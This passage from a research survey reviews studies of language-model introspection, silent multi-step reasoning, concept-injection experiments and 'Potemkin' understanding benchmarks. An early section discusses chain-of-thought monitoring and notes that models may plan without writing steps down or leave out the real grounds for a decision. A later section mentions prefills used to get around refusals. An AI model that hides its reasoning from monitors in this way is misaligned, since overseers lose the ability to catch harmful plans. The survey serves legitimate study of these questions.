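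All these experiments used small or older models, and more capable ones may combine facts silently more often. On questions about real people and places, Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between immediate and step-by-step answers was shrinking as models grew. But larger models may also have memorised more of the combined answers, so better silent reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

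### Why writing a step down helps

When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", it turns an internal result into a word and then reads that word as input at the bottom layer. "Texas" is now in the same form as in any question about Texas, so the model can look up the capital the way it learned to. By sharing weights, Zhang and colleagues' model achieves something similar without any text.

Writing also removes the limit on depth, because the model can use all its layers again for each new word. It can then work through a chain of ten facts as ten simple lookups. The result stays in the conversation for as long as the system keeps it, whereas the hangman host had no written record.

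Balesni and colleagues studied silent reasoning because developers hope to catch an AI system planning something harmful by reading its chain of thought. This works best if the system cannot plan silently. The Python example is a reason not to rely on models needing to write their steps down, even though the failures with invented facts might suggest that they do. The researchers recommend testing the monitoring directly, by giving a model a realistic task and checking whether a second model that reads its reasoning can catch misbehaviour. This test also allows for written reasoning that may omit the real grounds for a decision, as it did when models followed a hint without mentioning it.

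## Whether a model has access to its own states that an observer lacks

A model can draw on activations and cached results that a reader of the conversation can't see. It uses one such cached trace when it reports where its information came from, but an observer could have given the same reports by checking the document. To show that a model has privileged access, researchers need either a question that the model answers better than an observer, or a way to change its internal state without changing the text.

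### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked models hypothetical questions about themselves, such as whether their answer to a certain prompt would favour the short-term or the long-term option, and ran the prompts to check the answers. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's, and they remained accurate after further training changed the first model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues argued that the first model was using privileged access to itself.

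Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no evidence in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that models have access to their own states that an observer lacks. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where a researcher can measure what a model knows without asking it. A model gives every sentence a probability, and it prefers "the keys are here" to "the keys is here" if it gives the first a higher probability. The researcher can then ask the model which sentence is grammatical and compare its answer with the probabilities.

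A model's stated judgments and its probabilities both usually favored the right sentence, but this agreement isn't evidence of introspection, since any two competent judges of English would mostly agree. Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore compared the model's judgments with those of a second model that had nearly identical knowledge. The first model's judgments predicted its own probabilities no better than the second model's did.

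The two results can both be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, while Song, Hu and Mahowald tested models without such training. Li and colleagues' hint task showed how much such training can matter.

Binder and colleagues also used a different model as the observer, while Song, Hu and Mahowald used a near twin of the model being tested. Models closely related to the one being tested share much of its advantage over unrelated models, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, so a near twin might have closed much of the gap that Binder and colleagues found.

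The questions differed too. A model can predict its own choice by silently working through the hypothetical prompt and describing the result. To report its sentence probabilities, it would have to put into words a quantity that it normally uses only to choose the next token. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that silent simulation could explain their result, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. Simulation gives a model an advantage over observers who lack its weights, but it shows what the model would do and doesn't require the model to examine its current state. Anyone with a copy of the model could get the same information by running the prompt.

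### Planting a concept in the activations

The second approach is to change a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2025) did this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a method he calls concept injection.

He first needed a pattern of activations that stood for a known concept, such as bread. He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. He then added a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations during a different conversation:

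$$v_{\text{bread}} = a(\text{bread}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} a(w), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here $a(w)$ is the list of activations for the word $w$ at one layer, $h$ is the model's activations in the new conversation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

In that conversation, the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The text is the same with and without the injection, so someone reading it can't know the right answer.

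A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim had to come before the concept's name or along with it. This rules out cases where the injection makes the model talk about the concept and the model then infers the injection from its own words, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way up the model, and with a well-chosen injection strength. The typical rate across settings was lower. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought.

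To test whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The model did not say yes more often. He also tested whether the model said yes because doing so gave it an opening to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept it liked, Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors worked less well, with 9 successes in 100 trials even when they were much larger than the usual concept vectors.

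The wording of the question greatly affected the results. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Even a successful reply may be partly invented. After one injection derived from text in capital letters, the model correctly mentioned shouting but also called the thought "overly intense", which the experiment gives no way to check.

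### Disowning a word it did not choose

Lindsey also tested introspection without telling the model to look for an injection. This experiment used prefilling, which lets a user write the beginning or all of a model's reply. The model then continues the conversation as if it had written those words. People use prefills to get around a model's refusals, so it is useful for a model to be able to recognise words it wouldn't have chosen.

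In the experiment, the user shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word comes to mind. The experimenter fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence and judge that "bread" is an unlikely association, which an observer could also do. Or it could check the word against what it had been about to say, using results cached before the reply. To test which it does, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word appeared. Opus 4.1 then often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", although the visible conversation was unchanged.

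The model also made up explanations, which could not have been true because the experimenter had supplied the word. In one example, it explained the association confidently. In another, it began to explain but then withdrew the claim, apparently because the explanation was bizarre.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random sentence-word pairs, and compared injecting the matching concept with injecting a different concept and with no injection. Models disowned the word less often with the matching concept than in either of the other conditions. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but many of the other models also showed it.

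Two controls help interpret this result. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly during the injection, so the injection hadn't simply overwritten the text. Injecting the concept into the later question also put "bread" in the model's activations but had no similar effect, so the concept had to be there before the word, as an intention would be.

These results are strong evidence that the model's answer depends on its earlier internal state, but that state may not be an intention to say "bread". The injection could have made the sentence seem related to bread while leaving every word legible. The model would then be judging the word against a distorted reading of the sentence, without recalling any plan. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between consulting the raw text and consulting a finished intention, and the experiment doesn't show where the model falls.

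The experiment also shows why privileged access doesn't guarantee accuracy. An observer reading the transcript would correctly call "bread" an accident in both versions. The model got the answer wrong because it used information that the observer couldn't see and that the injection had altered. Without the injection, the same information would presumably help the model recognise words that someone else had inserted into its output.

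### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as successful only if the model both detected the injected thought and named it, but these are different achievements. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway, so once it has reported a thought, it may name the right concept without having checked its internal states for it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured detection and naming separately in much larger samples. They injected 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, at various layers and strengths, in nearly 88,000 trials. The table shows each model's highest detection rate and highest naming rate at any layer, among coherent replies. For Qwen, these came at different layers. The "apple" row covers wrong guesses at all layers.

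| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect a thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The naming scores are generous because the grader also accepted related concepts, such as "weather" for "lightning". The false-alarm test found no false alarms, but it was small, so the true rates could be up to about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

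If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Instead, 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" seems to be a default for Qwen, which gives the word a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama almost never says "apple" when asked the same, and Lederman and Mahowald don't know why it is Llama's most common wrong guess too.

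They then changed the conditions to see whether detection and naming would change together. In one test, they made the model reply with the concept's name, such as "Bread.", when the researcher first explained the experiment. This hint raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Naming therefore depended partly on the vector still pushing the model towards the word.

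The timing of the guesses fits this explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply on average, while correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen apparently tended to give its default guess unless the injection had time to override it. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model has a real signal that something is unusual but guesses what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people make up details after the fact.

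The controls also give some reason to doubt the detection rates. In one, Qwen read a transcript in which a researcher asks *another* model about injected thoughts, and was then asked whether that model had received one. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers an injection made it say yes about as often as it did about itself. At one of the more favourable settings, Qwen claimed that it could feel hands in 29% of its replies under injection, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It claimed to have received an injected thought itself more often than this, but some of those claims may also come from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions in this format.

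In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between questions about Qwen and questions about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this after noticing that the question about the other model was much longer. When they lengthened the question about Qwen to match, its detection rate also fell in the early layers. A shorter question about another model got many more yes answers, though often still fewer than the question about Qwen.

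### How the model comes to say yes

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the process behind these reports in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model the same question Lindsey had used and traced which features pushed its answer towards "Yes" or "No".

One group of features, called gate features, is active by default and pushes the model to answer no. A far larger group, the evidence carriers, responds to particular kinds of disturbance. Some respond to one subject, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and others are more general. The evidence carriers reduce the activity of the gate features, and if they reduce it enough, the model no longer answers no.

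Returning the top gate features to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the gates' reduced activity was copied into a run without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are therefore a substantial cause of the model's answer.

The gates had much less effect on naming the injected thought than on detecting it. To measure naming alone, the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the subject. Returning the gates to normal reduced correct naming from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection was easiest when the thought was injected in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the later layers. Both findings support Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming rely on largely separate processes.

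Macar and colleagues also have a neat argument against the idea that an injection merely pushes the model towards "yes". Suppose there were one direction $d$ that produced a yes. For any two concepts $A$ and $B$,

$$(v_A - v_B)\cdot d = -(v_B - v_A)\cdot d,$$

so injecting the difference between them could trigger a yes in one direction or the other, but not both. Yet among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both directions worked in 23.3% of cases. A single direction may contribute, but the model must also respond to disturbances in a less simple way.

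The behaviour appears only after the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Experiments with the OLMo models suggest that training on preferences between better and worse answers teaches a model to distinguish the two cases, while imitating good answers does not. No one had trained these models on injected thoughts, so the mechanism presumably developed for some other purpose.

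Later training may also teach a model to deny what it detects. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, and detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in that training, with no false alarms. A model that denies detecting anything may therefore be able to report more than it does.

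*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested whether three models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, could tell which of ten labelled tokens in a prompt had a concept injected at it. They picked the right token in 44–66% of the trials with an injection, compared with 10% expected from guessing. These figures come from concepts that the researchers had selected because the models located them well. The models also gave false alarms. In trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" only 63–89% of the time.

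Here too, different components influenced different parts of the model's report. A small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, influenced whether the model reported a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which token it named. When the researchers combined the first set's activity from an injection at one token with the later heads' activity from an injection at another, the model named the second token in about 38–40% of trials and the first in 3–5%.

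### Tasks that an observer can do from the text

Singh and colleagues question whether results like these should be called introspection. One of their objections concerns a different kind of experiment, in which a model learns to predict labels taken from its own activations.

Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences describing good and bad behaviour into two groups, according to where a model's activations for each sentence fell along a chosen direction. They showed the model examples labelled by group and asked it to label new sentences. It did so better than chance, but probably by sorting the sentences by their content, as a person could, rather than by reading its own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers matched or beat the model when trained only on the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them. When they chose a direction unrelated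 to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

The other study is closer to the question of documents and memory. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as "the capital of France is Rome". They measured how strongly a model's activations favoured the stored fact and the false one, divided each measure into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that received only the names "France" and "Rome", without being told that they came from a false statement. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the models'.

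| | Stored fact | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 54% |
| Classifier with two names, for Llama | 50% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier with two names, for Gemma | 57% | 50% |

This may be because models store stronger beliefs about well-known subjects, so the names alone indicate how strong a belief will be. A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour from the names is using general knowledge about which facts are famous.

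This objection doesn't apply to concept injection, because the text is the same in both kinds of trial and a classifier given only the text could do no better than chance. Singh and colleagues accept that the design requires privileged access.

### Internal tampering and strange input

One objection to concept injection is that a model may be detecting something more general than tampering. In Lindsey's trials, the model's activations were unusual exactly when someone had altered them, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would score the same as one that could detect tampering.

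To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight trials", in which the user's message tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. The message affects the model's activations through the text alone, without any injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, detecting a fair number of injections and raising few false alarms in normal trials. But they also frequently reported an injection in the gaslight trials.

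Perhaps they did so because they had no better option. In a second version, the models could answer that the text had been manipulated, that their activations had been manipulated, or that neither had. Llama performed near chance and mostly reported that its activations had changed, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably distinguish an injected thought from an instruction written in its prompt.

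Singh and colleagues require more for introspection than privileged access. They want evidence that the model represents something about its own state, such as that the state is unusual, and doesn't just react to it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The report would often be right, and the state would have caused it, but the rule wouldn't be monitoring the state in the sense they intend. They conclude that current experiments don't establish this stronger ability, but they leave open that models might have it.

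*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. It also shows that a vector's size alone doesn't explain the reports. With random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, models found the right token less often than chance. The concepts that models located best differed from the others more in how well the relevant attention heads picked up the change they caused than in the size of that change.

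This reply works well for the claim that models can notice an unusual state, but less well for the claim that they know what made it unusual. A woman who wakes up dizzy is right that something is wrong, even if she blames the fish she ate instead of the wine. A model that detects a concept's influence in a gaslight trial may likewise be right that its state is unusual and wrong that someone injected a thought. But the woman may have no better evidence, whereas the model has the explanation in its prompt and still gets the cause wrong, where an observer who read the prompt would do better.

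Singh and colleagues couldn't test Opus 4.1 because outsiders can't access its activations. The model might have done better on the gaslight trials than smaller open models did.

### Information that is easy to find

Locating a disturbance in a model's activations may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's activations at the same point in the text.

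OLMo's developers have published versions from throughout its training, so the researchers could follow both scores over time. Very early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of the main training, the classifier had reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The classifier learned from labelled examples, which the model did not have, but its early accuracy shows that the information was present long before the model could report it.

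Some of this information was present before any training. In a network with random weights, the classifier identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Even without training, attention carries traces of a disturbance to later tokens. In a further test on random networks, with larger injections and no question about altered sentences, a classifier still did better than chance after 256 more tokens of text.

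A model may therefore succeed at this task by learning to turn one prominent trace into a number, which requires much less than a general ability to inspect its own computation. The experiment doesn't establish that OLMo uses the same features as the classifier to report the sentence. The result also depended heavily on the injection. An injection four times the size of a layer's typical activations gave the 89.6% at the first layer but only 37.7% at the seventh.

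In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara found a similar gap between what a model contains and what it reports. According to Rubin and colleagues, his classifiers could recover information about an intervention even when the models' reports about it were unreliable.

### How far this access extends

The injection experiments support some privileged access, because the reports change with the activations while the text stays the same. Models are much better at reporting that something is unusual than at naming what it is, and continued steering explains many of the correct names. The smaller models that Singh and colleagues tested also could not tell whether the cause was an injection or the prompt.

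The prefill experiment suggests that models can sometimes use more than this. Injecting an unrelated concept would also make the model's state unusual, but the model was more likely to accept the prefilled word when the injected concept matched it. So the model was sensitive to the content of its earlier state, at least enough to check a particular word against it. Recognising a match is easier than naming a concept unaided, just as people often recognise a name they couldn't recall.

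Neither ability would have helped Haiku explain its sum. Anomaly detection works when something has gone wrong inside the model, and nothing had gone wrong when Haiku added 36 and 59 by its usual method. Nothing has gone wrong when a model adopts a user's suggestion either, since that is an ordinary effect of reading the prompt. To describe these influences correctly, a model would need access to the content of its normal processing, and the injection experiments give much weaker evidence of that.

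## Correct definitions followed by wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme. It replied correctly that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. The researchers then asked it to supply the missing last word in the third line of a four-line poem, "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___". The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the ABAB scheme required a word that rhymes with "out". GPT-4o supplied "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

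Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added two numbers correctly. GPT-4o, by contrast, stated a rule correctly and then broke it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of failure a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, facades that gave an illusion of substance. They claim that no person would give this combination of right and wrong answers.

### Why a short test works for people

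A teacher can't ask a pupil about every haiku, so she asks for a definition and perhaps an example or two. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku he writes, so one question is enough to expose it.

The paper turns this into a formal argument. Let $X$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that gives 1 to the texts it counts as valid. There is one correct interpretation, $f^*$, and a set $F_h$ of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions for which

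$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Longrightarrow\ f = f^*.$$

A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly therefore has the right interpretation, but this holds only for interpretations in $F_h$. A model that can misunderstand in ways people can't might answer everything in $S$ correctly and still have $f \ne f^*$, which the paper defines as potemkin understanding. So an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model would misunderstand in similar ways.

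This is a good reason not to infer too much from a model's exam results. However, the argument doesn't establish which questions are keystones. If a person can define a haiku correctly but can't write one, the definition was never a keystone. Researchers can only find out how often this happens by testing people. The definition of potemkin understanding is also very strict, since a single wrong verdict makes $f$ differ from $f^*$.

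### Thirty-two concepts and three tasks

Mancoridis and colleagues asked each of seven models to define 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use the concept in three ways.

In the classification task, the model had to label an example as a true instance of the concept or not. The researchers wrote literary examples and collected others from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view became the correct answer.

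In the generation task, the model had to produce an example of the concept that also met other requirements, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The table shows how often each model was wrong.

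| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

A model that guesses will misclassify half the examples, so the researchers double the classification error rate to make a score of 1 mean chance. Their overall classification score of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong about 28% of the time. They did not double the error rates for generating and editing, which have no 50% baseline.

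Mancoridis and colleagues also tried adding up to four classification questions to the keystone set, since a definition alone may be too weak a test. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it answered ten further questions correctly. They report that the share that met this standard rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with all four extra questions, which they call a modest gain. But the standard is hard to meet, since a model that got each question right 91% of the time, independently, would answer all ten correctly in only $0.91^{10} \approx 39\%$ of attempts.

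### Models that disagree with their own examples

A model that misapplies a concept may have a wrong but stable idea of it, like the pupil with the 5-8-5 haiku, or it may apply the concept differently from one occasion to the next. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models for five true and five false instances of each concept. Then, in a separate conversation, they showed each instance to the model that had written it and asked whether it was a true instance. The paper calls disagreement between the two steps incoherence.

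A second, automated procedure works with any subject. The model answers a question from the MMLU benchmark, and if the answer is correct, it writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then grades both versions, and the researchers count every grade that differs from the expected one. The table gives the share of disagreements in each test. The paper doubles both figures so that 1 again means chance.

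| Model | Disagreed with its own examples | Gave its own answers an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 7% | 41% |
| All models | 11% | 31% |

The two tests rank the models very differently, so they can't both measure the same general grasp of concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with its own examples more often than most models did, but it gave the fewest unexpected grades.

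The researchers describe the automated figure as a lower bound on misunderstanding. When the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right. The test misses wrong answers that the model accepts. In the researchers' example, Claude Sonnet 4 described two people meeting at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly called them third cousins, but then graded this answer as wrong.

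But a disagreement can have causes other than misunderstanding. The model may fail to insert an error when asked to, and then correctly accept an answer that the researchers expected it to reject. It may also reject a correct answer because the researchers told it to accept only answers that were completely correct, including their reasoning. The figure is a lower bound only if all the disagreements come from misunderstanding.

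### People also break rules they can state

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, a distinction that *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) traces to Gilbert Ryle. A tennis player can learn from a book how to serve, but needs practice to do it well. Students also memorise definitions for exams without being able to use them. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a reply to the Potemkin paper on the forum LessWrong, raises this as an objection and points out that the researchers tested no people on their tasks.

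The objection weakens the claim that no person would answer as the models did. The researchers defend the claim with examples of mistakes that people who understand a concept wouldn't make, and some of these are persuasive. It is hard to imagine someone explaining ABAB rhyme and then offering "soft" as a rhyme for "out", except through carelessness. But a few chosen examples can't show how people would do on the whole benchmark, which includes inventing games with particular equilibria. The reply's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models, though without data. (The reply also halves all three error rates, although the paper had doubled only the one for classifying, so its figures of 20% for generating and editing should be 40%.)

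An earlier form of the idea did include a human comparison. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding that people usually need to produce it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. The paper states its hypothesis as follows, where $g$ is performance at producing work of some kind, $u$ is performance at understanding it, $t$ is the task and $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large gap:

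$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \ \Longrightarrow\ u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon.$$

One study compared people and models on writing responses to the same prompts and on choosing the right response from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing and worse at choosing. This supports the premise that success at one task is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's. But the study compared producing work with judging it, so it doesn't show how often people fail to apply a concept they can define.

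### Newer models

The seven models in the benchmark were already old by 2026. The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts that the models had identified in benchmark questions. In two of its tests, which closely resemble the incoherence test, a model writes a valid or an invalid example of a concept and then judges it.

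Their scale runs the other way, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The ten models averaged 0.89 on their own valid examples and 0.67 on their invalid ones. If the models judged each example with a yes or no, they disagreed with themselves about 6% and 17% of the time. GPT-5.2 disagreed with about 7% of its valid examples and 16% of its invalid ones, and Opus 4.5 with about 5% and 13%. These rates are no better than o3-mini's 2%, but they are much better than the 31–32% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier paper, although the concepts were different and the samples were small.

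Some failures on other tests were more serious. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 with a standard error of 0.16, so it may have done no better than chance. Either it failed to recognise the right answer, or one of the other options in its rewritten question was still correct.

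Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that consistency doesn't make a model safe to use. They gave the models medical cases in which doctors had confirmed mistakes by earlier models. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for differences in benchmark performance. A model with a stable misconception will write a wrong example and then judge it correct, so a low incoherence score doesn't rule out this kind of misunderstanding.

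Invented rules are a better test of application, since a model can't have memorised examples of them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had three models work out and apply the laws of imaginary worlds, including one where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The researchers mainly worried that a model would state the right physics in words but calculate with the wrong physics, and in that world none did. Only 6 of the 15 trials passed every stage. Claude Opus 4.7's two failures came when it restated its rules in a form it could work with and dropped or distorted a rule it had first stated correctly.

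*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on strategy in markets where firms compete by location, and found a much larger gap between stating a strategy and applying it in a smaller model. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. Under one prompt format, the newer GPT-5-mini described the correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in the same percentage. The paper concludes that this closed the gap, but it also lists a gap of 14.8% for the same format, which suggests that many of the correct descriptions and correct actions came in different cases.

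These results don't show that newer models have the problem as badly as GPT-4o did, or that they are free of it. The models tested are also behind the best models of late 2026.

### Failures that come from the task

Some of the failures in the Potemkin benchmark may have little to do with the concept. In the game theory tasks, a model might have to invent a game whose mixed-strategy equilibrium has one player choosing her first action with a set probability $p$. In such an equilibrium, the players choose at random and neither can gain by changing the odds. Suppose each player has two actions. If the first player takes her first action, the second player gets $a$ or $b$, depending on his own choice, and if she takes her second action, he gets $c$ or $d$. He is willing to choose at random only if both of his actions pay equally well on average:

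$$pa + (1-p)c = pb + (1-p)d, \quad \text{so} \quad p(a-b) = (1-p)(d-c).$$

For $p = 0.3$, the model has to find numbers for which $a-b$ and $d-c$ are in the ratio 7 to 3, and then choose the first player's payoffs so that her actions also have equal expected payoffs. Someone who understands equilibrium well could still make a mistake here.

The results suggest that such requirements mattered. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task, but it classified 82% of the examples correctly and disagreed with only about 8% of the examples it had written itself. If it hadn't understood the concepts at all, it should have done much worse at classifying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed only 22% of the game theory generation tasks, but disagreed with about half of its own examples. Each of these generation failure rates is based on at most nine responses, one per concept.

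DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the Reddit posts used for psychological biases. Informed people can disagree about whether a post shows naive cynicism, the habit of assuming that others act from selfish motives, so some of R1's errors may be disagreements with the majority of a panel of three.

Other tasks gave the model no chance to write out its reasoning. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. The researchers then gave it sides of 7 and 2, asked for a possible third side and told it to reply with a single number. Any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct, but GPT-4o's was not. Models that can't combine two facts without writing out their reasoning often can when they do write it out, and the same may be true of applying a rule to a case. In the poem, too, GPT-4o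 had to pick a word without trying out alternatives. It chose "soft", which comes close to rhyming with "frost" and "lost", so the neighbouring lines may have influenced it more than the rule did. However, the automated procedure allowed models to think step by step before they answered and graded, and they still gave an unexpected grade 31% of the time.

Asking a model to judge correctness can bias it toward finding fault. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. All five models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were better at catching false definitions than at accepting true ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most looked for faults in correct definitions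 and sometimes invented them. The exception was Opus 4.6, which often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway.

Such a bias could account for some of the disagreements in the automated procedure, where a model that looks for faults will reject its own correct answers. It explains Mancoridis and Hitzig's results less well, because the models they tested disagreed with themselves more often over invalid examples than valid ones, presumably by accepting the invalid ones. Rejecting a standard's definition also isn't always a mistake. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable used to define the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, but engineers also use the word for settings of other kinds of model.

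### From a misapplied rule to "no understanding"

The benchmark is good evidence that a model's correct definition of a concept only weakly predicts whether it will apply the concept correctly. It is much weaker evidence that models don't understand the concepts at all. Seven models were right about 72% of the time on classification, where guessing would have given 50%, so they had learned something about what the concepts meant.

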